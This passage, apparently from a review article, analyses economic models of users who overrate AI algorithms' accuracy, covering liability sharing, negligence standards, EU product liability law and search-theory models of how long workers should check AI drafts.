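The user's belief is a weighted average of the truth and the best that any algorithm of this kind could do, and ε, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of her bias. The average lies above the truth because the best attainable accuracy does. That ceiling doesn't move when quality improves, so one percentage point of true improvement raises her belief by only 1 − ε points. In calculus terms, the slope is (1 − ε)p′(x). The second derivative is (1 − ε)p″(x), which is negative because p″(x) is, so the perceived curve is concave like the true one. (At ε = 1 she would believe every algorithm perfect of its kind, and the curve would be flat.)

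If the ceiling on accuracy is 100%, the user's believed error rate is (1 − ε) times the true rate, so she understates the true rate by a factor of m = 1/(1 − ε) at every level of quality. For example, if she believes the accuracy is 0.95 when it is 0.90, then ε = 0.5 and m = 2. If the ceiling is lower, m shrinks towards 1 as the algorithm's accuracy approaches the ceiling.

One interpretation, given in a footnote, is that the user overestimates the algorithm's quality but knows that returns to quality diminish. She places the algorithm too far along the curve of returns, where it is flatter, and so expects too little from the next improvement. The footnote's summary, that she overestimates quality "but not its marginal effect", is loosely worded, since in the model she underestimates the marginal effect.

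Another formula, p̂(x) = p(x + δ), fits the footnote more directly. It describes a user who knows the true curve but overrates quality by a fixed amount δ. The slope of her perceived curve at x is p′(x + δ), which is smaller than p′(x) because a concave curve gets flatter as x increases. The table compares the two forms for an invented curve, p(x) = 1 − ½(1 − x)², whose ceiling is 100%.

| Quality x | True accuracy | Believed: blend with the ceiling, ε = 0.5 | Believed: quality overrated by δ = 0.2 |
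|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 91% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Raising quality from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 10 points of true accuracy. The user whose belief follows the blend expects 5, and the user who misplaces the algorithm on the curve expects 6, so both undervalue the improvement. With the blend, m is 2 in every row. With the fixed misjudgment, m rises from about 1.6 at the bottom of the scale to 4 at a quality of 0.6, and at 0.8 the user thinks that there are no errors left. Both forms affect a developer's choice of quality in the same direction, but once the algorithm is good, the fixed misjudgment is much more dangerous for a user deciding whether to make an effort.

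The argument holds only if the true curve is concave. If accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, a user who overrated a mediocre algorithm could think it was already on the steep part of the curve and expect too much from an improvement.

Miceli, Segerson and Wang (2013) modeled almost the same bias for ordinary products in *Products Liability When Consumers Vary in Their Susceptibility to Harm*. In their model, the risk of an accident falls at a decreasing rate as the manufacturer spends more on safety, and buyers perceive only a fraction λ of that risk. The blend gives the same formula when the ceiling is 100%, with λ equal to 1 − ε. In their model too, firms spend too little on safety when buyers bear the harm and underestimate it.

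Experiments on how people use information give some support to the flatter slope, but less to the higher level. In the laboratory study *Belief updating and the demand for information*, Ambuehl and Li (2018) found that people respond too weakly when a signal becomes more informative, and so undervalue high-quality information. They also found that people disproportionately like information that may give certainty. Such buyers would pay a developer too little for most improvements, but perhaps not for one that made the algorithm perfectly accurate.

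Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. Their participants also responded too little to differences in strength. But they overrated only weak signals, which were right less than about 64% of the time, and underrated stronger ones. The estimates imply that people treat a signal with 90% accuracy as if it had about 83%. An algorithm worth buying usually does better than 64%, so on this evidence its users would underrate it. The bias in the model could still occur, because the participants could work out how reliable each signal was, while someone who buys an algorithm has to guess its accuracy and may guess too high before she draws any conclusions from its predictions.

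### Why the developer underinvests

When an algorithm becomes more accurate, the user pays a higher price for it because she expects to pay less in liability, and the developer's own liability also falls. The developer calculates its own savings correctly, but the price reflects the savings the user perceives. If she makes no judgment effort and her belief follows the blend, the developer's gain from an improvement is 1 − αε times the gain to society. The two gains are equal only if the user has no bias or no liability.

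Suppose the true accuracy curve is the one in the table, ε is 0.5, judgment costs too much to be worthwhile, and an extra unit of quality costs 2.5x/(1 − x) at quality x. This cost formula is also invented. As the model requires, it starts at zero and grows without limit as quality approaches 1.

| User's share of liability α | Quality chosen | True error rate | Believed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
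| 0 | 0.80 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.77 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 0.73 | 3.6% | 1.8% |

The top row also shows the algorithm quality that is best for society. A fully liable user gets an algorithm that errs nearly twice as often as the one in that row, but she believes it errs slightly less often.

If the user does make the judgment effort, moving liability to the developer reduces its underinvestment in quality, but even full liability does not eliminate it. Once she has found that the risky decision yields w in the good state, she is certain to get w if the prediction is right, but gets it only with probability v if the prediction is wrong. Accuracy therefore raises her own gain as well as lowering the harm, and she underrates both benefits.

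### When to share the liability

When the judgment effort costs more than it saves, nobody should make it, and the best rule is to make the developer fully liable. The user's belief then has no effect on quality or on what she pays. Miceli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for buyers who all face the same harm and underestimate the risk.

Where the effort is worthwhile, full developer liability has a drawback: a user who pays for none of the harm has no reason to make the effort. The policymaker then wants to give the developer as much liability as possible while leaving the user just enough to keep her making the effort. Setting the threshold equal to k and solving for α gives the share she must bear:

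α = [vw + k / ((1 − v)(1 − p̂))] / h.

In the running example, with a true accuracy of 0.90 and a belief of 0.95, an effort cost of 1 requires the user to bear 50% of the harm, and a cost of 2 requires 90%. A calibrated user would need only 30% and 50%. Once the cost exceeds 2.25, the biased user would have to bear more than all of the harm, so no division of liability can get her to make the effort. Society would still gain from the effort up to a cost of 4.5. (These figures keep quality fixed. In the full model, the developer adjusts it when α changes.)

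Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that sharing liability is best if the user is biased and two further conditions hold. First, some share of liability, up to 100%, must be enough to induce the user's effort. Second, society must be better off with that effort, despite the poorer algorithm, than with either a fully liable developer and no effort or no algorithm at all. If either condition fails, they make the developer fully liable.

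If the user has no bias, making her fully liable is optimal. She makes the effort whenever it is worthwhile, and the price she is willing to pay rewards the developer correctly for quality. The case for sharing liability therefore depends on the bias, and a policymaker would need to know a lot about the bias to set the right share.

### A minimum standard of quality

Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a court sets a minimum quality for the algorithm. If the developer meets that standard, the user pays for all the harm; otherwise, the developer does. The standard can't cover the user's judgment effort, because nobody can observe how hard she thought.

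With the curve and costs used above, the best standard is a quality of 0.80. A developer that meets it makes a profit of about 2.48 per prediction, including 0.50 that the user overpays. A developer that falls short bears all the harm, loses the overpayment, and makes less than 1.98. The developer therefore meets the standard but doesn't exceed it, because users would pay too little for the extra quality. A minimum standard is the right remedy because the bias gives the developer an incentive to provide too little quality.

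From this, Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that a negligence rule generally achieves the best possible outcome. Their argument works for quality but is incomplete for effort. They write that the user then uses the algorithm in a socially optimal way because she bears the whole expected harm. She pays for all the harm that occurs, but she still underestimates how often it will occur.

The model's formal result sorts cases by the biased user's threshold but omits the calibrated user's. When the true accuracy is 0.90 and she believes it is 0.95, a fully liable user skips effort that costs 3, although that effort is worth 4.5 to her and to society. A quality standard doesn't change that. The liability rule restores the full optimum only where effort costs less than the biased threshold or more than the true one, because in those cases her mistake doesn't affect what she does.

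The rule also depends on the user underrating improvements to the algorithm. If she overrated them, the developer would invest too much, and a minimum requirement could not prevent that. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) allows for users who overrate improvements.

Even in the 2022 version, a court would find the standard hard to apply, because it would need to know how much an extra unit of investment improves accuracy and what it costs. The developer knows both better than the court does. If the standard is too low, quality will be too low, and the user won't fully notice. If it is too high, the developer may prefer to ignore it and accept liability, and a user who expects this has no reason to make the effort. Developers may also misjudge a standard that the law can state only in vague terms. After an accident, a court may be unable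 to tell whether a wrong prediction came from careless development, poor training data or misuse. The 2022 version predicts that such mistakes will push developers towards too much quality. It leaves the choice between negligence and shared liability open, and suggests that finding the right share may take less information than finding the right standard.

An older argument for negligence concerns the quantity sold, not users' effort. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, by Polinsky and Rogerson, studies buyers who underestimate their losses from a product. Under a negligence rule, these buyers purchase more than they would if the firm paid for the losses. This partly offsets the tendency of a firm with market power to sell too little, so negligence is the better rule if market power is large enough. The 2022 model excludes this benefit because its users are all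 alike and each buys at most one prediction.

European law has since moved towards making developers liable. Obidzinski and Oytana report that the European Union extended its Product Liability Directive to software in October 2024. That directive makes producers pay for harm from defective products even without proof of fault. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was withdrawn in February 2025.

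## The 2025 liability model: graded effort and misjudged gains in accuracy

In the 2022 model, the user either makes a judgment effort or doesn't, and she always expects too little from a better algorithm. Obidzinski and Oytana dropped both assumptions in a new version of the model, presented in a June 2025 working paper. The user now chooses how much effort to make, and she may expect either too little or too much from an improvement.

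A doctor still buys a prediction and gives an intensive treatment only if the prediction is favourable. Before treating, she can try to find out whether the treatment would benefit this patient. If the patient has the disease, treatment yields a benefit b with probability v and nothing otherwise. If he doesn't, treatment always causes a loss c. (In this section, c is this loss, not the cost of a check.) The doctor's effort, e, is the probability, from 0 to 1, that she learns what the benefit would be. Each further increase in effort is harder for her than the last.

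The developer now chooses the accuracy p directly, from 50% upwards. Because returns diminish, going from 98% to 99% costs more than going from 90% to 91%, and the cost of a further point grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The liability share α also covers more than before. The user bears a share α of every loss from a wrong prediction, including the benefit that an ill patient misses when the algorithm wrongly clears him, and the developer bears the rest.

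### Effort as a matter of degree

After a favourable prediction, the doctor causes a loss if the prediction is wrong and she treats anyway. She holds back only if the treatment would be useless even to an ill patient (probability 1 − v) and her effort reveals this (probability e). The expected loss is therefore (1 − p)(1 − (1 − v)e)c, and a further unit of effort lowers it by (1 − p)(1 − v)c. The doctor pays a share α of the loss and believes that the accuracy is p̂, so she increases her effort until

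α(1 − p̂)(1 − v)c = the marginal cost of effort.

Suppose she is fully liable (α = 1), v is 0.5, c is 100, and effort costs her 10e², so its marginal cost is 20e. If she knows the accuracy is 0.90, the left side is 5 and she chooses an effort of 0.25. If she believes it is 0.95, the left side is 2.5 and she chooses 0.125.

The missing effort raises the expected harm per favourable prediction from 8.75 to about 9.38. It also saves the biased doctor 0.47 in effort, so the net loss is only 0.16. The loss is small because the last bits of effort prevent barely more harm than the effort itself is worth. A calibrated doctor's effort produces a net gain of 0.625, and the biased doctor still gets three-quarters of that.

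With this cost formula, the user loses a share of the gain equal to (1 − 1/m)², where m is the true error rate divided by the believed one. That share is under 1% when m is 1.1, 25% when m is 2, and 81% when m is 10. In the 2022 version, a mistaken belief has no effect until it passes a threshold, at which point the user stops making the effort altogether. In the 2025 model, any overestimate of accuracy reduces effort, but a slight one does almost no harm.

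Proposition 1 gives the general result that, for a given accuracy, fully liable users make the socially best effort if they judge the algorithm correctly and too little effort if they overrate it.

The effort condition also shows why beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour. The doctor's share of the loss, α, and the believed error rate, 1 − p̂, enter it only as a product. A doctor who bears the whole loss but believes the error rate is half its true value therefore makes the same effort as a calibrated doctor who bears half the loss.

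Much of a fall in effort may involve no mistake. Without the algorithm, the doctor in this model has a signal no better than a coin toss and bears every loss herself. The left side of the condition is then 25, and she makes the full effort of 1. (The formula 10e² allows this, but Obidzinski and Oytana require a marginal cost that rises without limit, which would keep her just short of 1.) Buying a prediction that is 90% accurate lowers a calibrated doctor's effort from 1 to 0.25, which is effort crowd-out with correct beliefs. Only the further fall to 0.125 comes from overrating the algorithm.

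### How misjudged gains affect accuracy

As before, a fully liable user pays only for the improvement she perceives. The slope, p̂′, is the increase in accuracy she perceives for each point of true increase. The developer compares its costs with p̂′ times the true benefit of accuracy, so under full user liability it stops improving the algorithm too early if the slope is below 1 and too late if it is above 1 (Proposition 2). As in the 2022 model, full user liability is best for a user without the bias, whose slope is 1.

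Obidzinski and Oytana require only that the user's belief, p̂, lies above p and rises with it, and they don't give a formula. The choice of formula matters a lot, because users who hold the same belief about today's algorithm can differ considerably in how fast that belief rises with p. In the table, b is 40, so the expected benefit of treating an ill patient is 20. One more unit of accuracy costs the developer 13.4(p − ½)/(1 − p), a formula invented for this example. The user is fully liable throughout.

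| What the user believes | Belief when the truth is 90% | Slope there | Accuracy the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90% | 1 | 90.0% |
| Half the true error rate | 95% | 0.5 | 83.6% |
| Five points more than the truth | 95% | 1 | 90.5% |
| Distance above chance stretched by an eighth | 95% | 1.125 | 91.5% |

In the second row, the user divides the error rate by m = 2, so her slope is 1/m. The 2022 blend reduces to the same formula when its ceiling is 100%. With a ceiling of 97%, a belief of 95% would require a bias ε of about 0.71, and the slope would be 0.29.

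In the last row, p̂ = ½ + 1.125(p − ½), capped at 100%. This user knows that a coin toss is worthless but exaggerates how much better than a coin toss the algorithm is. She overpays for improvements, so the developer makes the algorithm too accurate. The third row is the borderline case. The developer chooses an accuracy slightly above 90% because the user makes too little effort, so wrong predictions do more damage and accuracy is worth more. Given her effort, 90.5% is the right level. For the user in the last row, the right level would be 90.6%, and the developer exceeds it by just under one percentage point.

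Obidzinski and Oytana's 2024 model of inattention uses a related formula, in which an inattentive user's action is a weighted average of the appropriate action and a default. If someone estimated accuracy this way, the slope of her estimate against true accuracy would be the weight on the truth, which is below 1. She would overestimate an algorithm's accuracy until the true accuracy exceeded her default, and underestimate it after that.

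### Why overrated gains run out

A slope above 1 can't last all the way to perfection. Obidzinski and Oytana don't make this argument, but it follows from the fact that no probability exceeds 1. As the true accuracy rises from p to 1, it gains 1 − p. The believed accuracy starts at p̂ and can gain at most 1 − p̂. The average slope over that range is therefore at most

(1 − p̂) / (1 − p) = 1/m,

which is below 1 for anyone who overrates the algorithm.

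When true accuracy is 90% and believed accuracy is 95%, belief can rise by at most five points over the remaining ten points of true accuracy, so its average slope is at most 0.5. For example, the user who stretches the distance above chance believes the algorithm is perfect once its true accuracy reaches 94.4%, and she sees no value in any improvement beyond that. On average over the ten points, she is willing to pay as little for accuracy as the user who halves the error rate.

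The same kind of arithmetic shows that users can overestimate improvements below today's accuracy. If a user correctly rates a coin toss at 50% but rates a 90% accurate algorithm at 95%, her estimate rises 45 points while true accuracy rises 40, so she must overestimate some of the improvements in between. The user who believes the error rate is half its true value avoids this only by believing that a coin toss is right 75% of the time. It seems more likely that people can recognise a useless algorithm, in which case they would overvalue some early improvements and undervalue many later ones.

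But the bound applies to an average, and a developer responds to the slope at the point where it stops investing. It can therefore still overinvest at 91.5%, as in the table. However, overinvestment becomes harder to sustain as algorithms approach perfection, because the user's belief has less room to rise.

A user who expects diminishing returns can still overestimate or underestimate each gain. On the 2022 section's invented quality curve, raising quality from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 14 points of true accuracy, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 10. The user who stretches the part of accuracy above chance believes the gains are 15.75 and 11.25 points. Both are too large, but the second is still smaller than the first. For the step from 0.6 to 0.8, she expects a gain of only 2.75 points, when the true gain is 6, because her believed accuracy reaches 100% and can't rise further.

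### When sharing the liability helps

Proposition 3 asks whether society gains if the developer takes over a little of a fully liable user's share. The change affects both accuracy and effort, and their combined effect must lower the total cost of errors, effort and accuracy. (The paper prints the combined inequality with its sign reversed, but the surrounding derivation makes the intended direction clear.)

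If the slope is above 1, a liable developer chooses lower accuracy, which corrects the excess. If the slope is below 1, liability has two opposing effects. The developer recognises the full benefit of accuracy on its own share of the losses, which encourages it to invest more. But it also knows that a more accurate algorithm makes the user try less hard, and it now pays for some of the resulting harm.

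In the example where the user halves the error rate, the first force is much stronger:

| User's share of liability | Accuracy | Effort | Total cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.6% | 0.21 | 12.18 |
| 50% | 88.0% | 0.07 | 11.47 |
| 20% | 89.9% | 0.03 | 11.37 |
| 0 | 90.9% | 0 | 11.39 |
| Social optimum | 90.0% | 0.25 | 11.11 |

Sharing liability is best here, with the user bearing roughly a fifth of the losses, but it barely improves on making the developer fully liable. Nearly all the benefit comes from better accuracy, and almost no effort goes into checking predictions.

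But an overestimate alone doesn't justify sharing liability. If the user overestimates accuracy by a constant five points, accuracy is already right for her level of effort, and moving liability to the developer mostly makes her try less. The total cost rises from 11.20 under full user liability to 11.28 at an even split and 11.39 under full developer liability. Proposition 1 rules out reaching the social optimum when the slope is exactly 1, because the user's effort is still too low, although Obidzinski and Oytana suggest in passing that the optimum is attainable in that case. Here, 11.20 is above the optimum of 11.11. For the user who stretches the distance above chance, sharing liability lowers the total cost by only about 0.001.

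The abstract also raises the possibility that a user might try harder when the developer bears more of the liability. This could happen if the developer responds by making the algorithm less accurate and the user notices. Her effort depends on the product of her share of the liability, α, and the error rate she believes the algorithm has, so cutting her share from 100% to 95% raises her effort only if that believed rate rises by more than 5.3%. With the stretched belief, it rises by only about 2%, from 3.35% to 3.42%, so her effort falls.

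### The bias as a share of the errors

In the condition for Proposition 3, the effect through effort carries a weight of

(p̂ − p) / (1 − p).

This is the overestimate divided by the true error rate. It equals 1 − 1/m, and it is the share of the algorithm's errors that the user doesn't expect. Because the true error rate is the denominator, the fraction can be close to 1 for a very reliable system. For the two earlier users who each overrate accuracy by 0.9 points, it is 0.03 at a true accuracy of 69.1% and 0.9 at 99%. (The paper also describes the fraction as the percentage by which perceived accuracy exceeds true accuracy. In the 99% case that percentage is only 0.9%.)

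Obidzinski and Oytana infer that the effect through effort tends to be stronger when the overestimate is large and the algorithm very reliable. A larger overestimate does strengthen the effect, but it doesn't follow that high reliability does. The fraction multiplies the benefit of effort, which is proportional to the error rate 1 − p. The 1 − p terms cancel, leaving ½(1 − v)c(p̂ − p), so the effect depends on the gap in percentage points.

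With the effort costs used above, both users who overrate accuracy by 0.9 points lose about 0.005 per favourable prediction. This is less than a thousandth of what the user of the 69.1% algorithm could gain from effort, but 81% of what the user of the 99% algorithm could gain, because effort adds little when the algorithm is already very reliable.

### What the fixed decision rule leaves out

As in 2022, the doctor must treat after every favourable prediction unless she has learned that treatment would be useless. Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledge that this isn't always the best rule, but say it is relevant to how people work with machines and much easier to analyse.

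The rule is reasonable when b is 40. Treating after a favourable prediction that is 90% accurate then yields an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. If b is 20, it yields −1, and a calibrated doctor who could choose would treat only after learning that the patient would benefit. A doctor who believes the accuracy is 95% expects 4.5 and treats by default. After accounting for the effort each doctor would make, her mistake causes an average loss of 0.93 per favourable prediction, about six times the 0.16 in the first example. Most of that loss comes from acting on a prediction she should have set aside, whereas the fixed rule makes both doctors act on it.

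With free choice, an overestimate can even increase effort. Suppose b is still 20, the true accuracy is 85% and the doctor believes it is 90%. At either accuracy she wouldn't treat by default, so effort is useful because it may give her a reason to treat. A unit of effort is worth 1 at the true accuracy and 4 at the believed one, so the overestimate raises her effort from 0.05 to 0.20. As with ordinary checking, this reversal occurs only if the user would otherwise ignore the algorithm. Proposition 1 therefore applies to people who act on favourable predictions by default.

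The fixed rule also applies to a doctor without the algorithm, which makes the algorithm seem more valuable than it is. She decides whether to treat by tossing a coin, at an average cost of 22.5 with b back at 40. The 90% algorithm reduces this to about 5.7, so she would pay up to 16.8 for a prediction. But never treating anyone would cost her only 10. Compared with never treating, the prediction is worth 4.3, less than the 5.4 the developer spends on accuracy. In the model, the developer therefore earns a large profit on an algorithm that leaves society worse off than never treating. This doesn't affect the comparisons between liability rules, which assume the algorithm is sold, but it matters for whether anyone should build it.

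### Does the monopoly matter?

The developer is again a monopolist. With identical users, competition would again change only the price, because rival developers would choose the same accuracy as a monopolist, the one that looks best to the user for its cost.

The assumption matters more if users differ. Suppose doctors would never treat without the prediction. A calibrated doctor would then pay up to 4.3 for it, and one who believes the algorithm is 95% accurate would pay up to 7.1. If more than about 61% of doctors overrate the algorithm this much, a monopolist that must charge everyone the same price earns more by charging 7.1 and selling only to them. The calibrated doctors, who would have made the right effort, then don't buy the prediction.

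In the 2024 inattention model, where users differ, Obidzinski and Oytana show that greater manufacturer liability can slow adoption. A quarter of the users in their example don't realise that their attention will lapse, and they value the AI system less than the others do. A fully liable manufacturer earns a profit of 1 by charging 32 and selling to everyone, but 2 by charging 42 and selling only to the other users. A model with a single representative user can't capture this effect.

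### Users who underrate the algorithm, and ways to correct beliefs

Some people underestimate an algorithm's accuracy instead. Obidzinski and Oytana cite evidence of radiologists who made too little use of predictions, managers who relied on them too much, and child-protection workers who showed no significant bias either way. They argue that their model also covers algorithm aversion. A user who underrates accuracy makes too much effort, and the developer's choice still depends on whether the user overrates or underrates improvements in accuracy.

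The result about effort again depends on the fixed rule. When b is 40, a doctor in the model who thinks the algorithm is only 70% accurate makes an effort of 0.75. If she could choose, she would make none, because nothing she could learn would make her act on the prediction. Even for a patient who would certainly benefit from treatment if ill, she would expect treatment to yield 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2. People who distrust an algorithm may well ignore it rather than study its predictions closely.

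The paper leaves attempts to correct users' beliefs to future work, but its framework suggests that they could lower the total cost more than adjusting liability would. For the user who halves the error rate, the best sharing rule lowers the total cost from 12.18 to 11.37, whereas a correct belief combined with full user liability would lower it to 11.11. Correcting her belief also requires knowing only the algorithm's error rate, while a policymaker setting the best share must also know the user's belief, her slope and everyone's costs. Convincing the user of the error rate may be harder than measuring it. Obidzinski and Oytana note that explaining how an algorithm reaches its predictions has had little success in correcting overestimates.

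As of early December 2026, European law relies mainly on developer liability, with a modest requirement to warn users. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers commercial software that reaches the market after 8 December 2026. A doctor's failure to check a prediction doesn't reduce what a patient injured by defective software can claim from the developer, although national law may let the developer recover part of that amount from the doctor. This stops short of the model's full developer liability, because software can make a wrong prediction and still be as safe as people are entitled to expect, in which case it isn't defective. The European Commission officially withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025 (*Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). A year later, members of the European Parliament were divided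 over whether to revive it, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). The AI Act deals with users' beliefs more directly. Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty falls on providers although the bias arises where people use the system, and that the Act requires only awareness. A general warning doesn't tell users how often the algorithm errs. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

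## Two 2026 models of workers who check AI drafts

Two models from 2026 study a worker who looks for errors in an AI system's draft, whereas the doctor's effort in the liability models never tests the prediction itself. Lijo works out how many minutes the worker should spend looking. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also let the worker decide whether to give the AI the task at all.

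### Checking as a search

Lijo treats an error in a draft as something hidden in an area that a searcher has to cover. The mathematics comes from the Second World War, when a US Navy research group wanted an efficient way to find hostile submarines (Hong, 2026, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*). Bernard Koopman set out the theory in a confidential report in 1946 and later published the part on how to distribute search effort (Koopman, 1957).

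*The Theory of Search* (1996), the U.S. Coast Guard's simplified account of this work, derives the basic law from the case of a searcher who wanders at random over an area. Each short stretch of her path has the same small chance of passing the target, however much ground she has already covered. The chance that she misses it on every stretch is the product of the chances of missing it on each one, so it shrinks exponentially as her path gets longer.

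In Lijo's version, a worker who checks a draft for V minutes has a 1 − e^(−V/κ) chance of finding an error, if there is one, where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find it. If κ is 5 minutes, the worker finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) make the same assumption in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* for AI agents that verify answers before reselling them.

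### How long a calibrated worker should check

Suppose an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and 600 minutes to put right later if she doesn't. Finding it saves 590 minutes, which is the L of the general checking rule. Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that there are no false alarms. The worker decides in advance how long to check, and she counts the 600 minutes as her own time, even if someone else will do the later work.

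After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error she has missed is r × e^(−V/κ). In the next minute she would find such an error with a chance of roughly 1/κ, which would save L. The minute itself costs one minute. She should therefore go on until the two are equal, which happens when

r × e^(−V/κ) = κ / L.

Lijo calls the right-hand side the threshold, written here as r† ("r-dagger"). In the example it is 5/590, or 0.85%. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

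V = κ ln(r / r†).

If the AI's error rate is below r†, even the first minute isn't worth spending, and she should use the draft unchecked.

The left-hand side of the first equation is also the share of drafts that go out with an error. For a calibrated worker who checks at all, that share is 0.85%, whatever the AI's error rate. She checks each draft for 15.8 minutes if the AI errs in 20% of drafts, and for 4.3 minutes if it errs in 2%. The better AI saves her 11.5 minutes per draft, but just as many drafts go out with an error. That number falls only when the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, where she stops checking and all of the AI's errors get through.

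Making errors easier to find does improve the work. If κ falls to 2.5 minutes, for example because the draft links each figure to its source, r† halves to 0.42%. At an error rate of 20%, she then misses half as many errors and spends only 9.6 minutes checking.

The logarithm comes from Koopman's work in search theory, where it determines how a searcher divides her effort between places. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) gives a version in which the effort at each place rises with the log of the chance that the target is there. Lijo's draft is the simplest case, with only one place to search.

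### What a more accurate AI saves

Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves κ ln 10 minutes of checking (about 11.5 in the example), as long as checking is still worthwhile. An improvement from 90% to 99% accuracy can therefore save as much time as one from 99% to 99.9%.

The two steps are equal only when the stakes are high enough that r† is 0.1% or lower. At κ = 5, a missed error must then lose at least 5,000 minutes (83 hours) more than a repaired one. If the extra loss is 590 minutes, the first step saves 11.5 minutes of checking and the second only 0.8, because the worker stops checking once accuracy passes 99.15%.

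Each step up in quality can therefore save more time than the last even as it adds less accuracy. On the invented quality curve from the 2022 model, raising quality from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the error rate from 18% to 8%, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts it from 8% to 2%. The second step saves 6.9 minutes of checking and the first saves 4.1, because the time saved depends on the ratio of the error rates. Once the worker no longer checks, the time savings diminish too, because each point of accuracy saves the same 6 minutes of later trouble and each unit of quality adds fewer points.

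### Believing that errors are rarer than they are

Now suppose the worker believes that the error rate is r/m, which is only one of several forms an overestimate can take. As long as r/m is still above the threshold, she checks for κ ln m fewer minutes and lets through m times as many errors. The extra errors make up a share (m − 1)r† of all drafts and cost L each. Since r† × L equals κ, they cost (m − 1)κ in total. Subtracting the minutes she saves leaves a net loss of

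κ(m − 1 − ln m).

If the AI errs in 20% of drafts and she believes it errs in 2%, m is 10. Her checking time falls from 15.8 to 4.3 minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. She saves 11.5 minutes of checking, but the extra errors add 45 minutes, so each draft takes 33.5 minutes more overall. A manager who timed only the worker would see an improvement, because she finishes about 12 minutes sooner, including 0.8 minutes she no longer spends repairing errors she would have found.

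Lijo's worker still gets about two-thirds of what a calibrated worker gains from checking, because she does more than a quarter of the right amount and is most likely to find errors in the early minutes. In the 2025 liability model, a user with the same m makes only a tenth of the right effort and keeps 19% of a calibrated user's gain.

The next table keeps m at 10 and varies the AI's true error rate.

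| True error rate | Minutes of checking, calibrated | Errors let through, calibrated | Minutes of checking, m = 10 | Errors let through, m = 10 | Minutes lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 0.85% | 4.3 | 8.5% | 33.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 0.8 | 8.5% | 33.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 0.85% | 0 | 5% | 15.6 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 0 | 2% | 2.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |

The worker who overrates the AI doesn't check its drafts at all when its true error rate is below 8.5%. In that range, her loss shrinks as the AI improves, because she has fewer errors to miss.

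A worker can also underrate the AI. If she believes that errors are ten times more common than they are, m is 0.1, and the same formula gives a loss of 7.0 minutes. If her estimate is off by a factor of two, she loses 1.5 minutes by overrating the AI or 1.0 by underrating it. Understating the error rate is worse because the extra errors grow in proportion to m, while the time wasted on unnecessary checks grows only with its logarithm. Lijo advises people who must be wrong about a model to be wrong "in the paranoid direction".

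The advice has a limit, as the table shows. At a true error rate of 2%, a worker who overrates the AI tenfold loses only 2.5 minutes, while one who underrates it tenfold loses 7.0. Skipping a check loses at most what the check was worth, which is little at this error rate. With these time values, overrating the AI tenfold loses more time than underrating it tenfold only if the AI errs in more than about 3.1% of drafts.

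Lijo doesn't discuss it, but his formulas also imply how much users will value improvements to the AI. If m is 2 and a new version cuts the true error rate from 20% to 2%, a calibrated worker saves 13.3 minutes per draft, 11.5 of them from checking and the rest from repairs. The biased worker thinks the error rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, and expects to save 12.4 minutes. She is nearly right because halving both error rates leaves their ratio unchanged. In the liability models, the same belief makes her see only half the value of an improvement. Here, something similar happens only after she has stopped checking. If the true rate then falls from 1% to 0.5%, the improvement saves 3 minutes of later trouble, but she expects it to save 1.5.

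### What survives when people search differently

A worker who reads a draft line by line does not search at random. The U.S. Coast Guard document compares a random searcher with one who sweeps an area in evenly spaced tracks and never misses anything within range. The second searcher's chance of detection rises in a straight line with effort until she has covered the whole area. With just enough effort to cover the area once, she is certain to find the target, while the random searcher has a 63% chance. A standard model of looking for objects from an aircraft gives 79%. Koopman thought all real searches lay between the two extremes. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called the exponential law fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others.

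If detection rises in a straight line with time spent checking, every minute is as productive as the last, so the worker should check everything or nothing. A mistaken belief then does harm only if it moves her across the break-even point, as in the wrist clinic.

Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a lower believed error rate never makes the best check longer, because it lowers the value of every additional minute. Someone who overrates the AI will therefore finish no later than a calibrated worker and let through no fewer errors. The logarithm, the constant share of missed errors and the figure of 33.5 minutes all depend on the exponential law. When Lijo tried two other curves, one where errors get harder to find as the check goes on and one where they get easier, the calibrated worker's share of missed errors was no longer constant. The biased worker was faster and worse in 11 of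 12 comparisons and no different in the other.

The exact results also depend on the worker committing to a fixed checking time. If she instead stops at the first error she finds, a better AI leads to slightly worse work. A calibrated worker then lets errors through in 0.60% of drafts when the AI errs in 30% of them, and in 0.84% when it errs in 2%.

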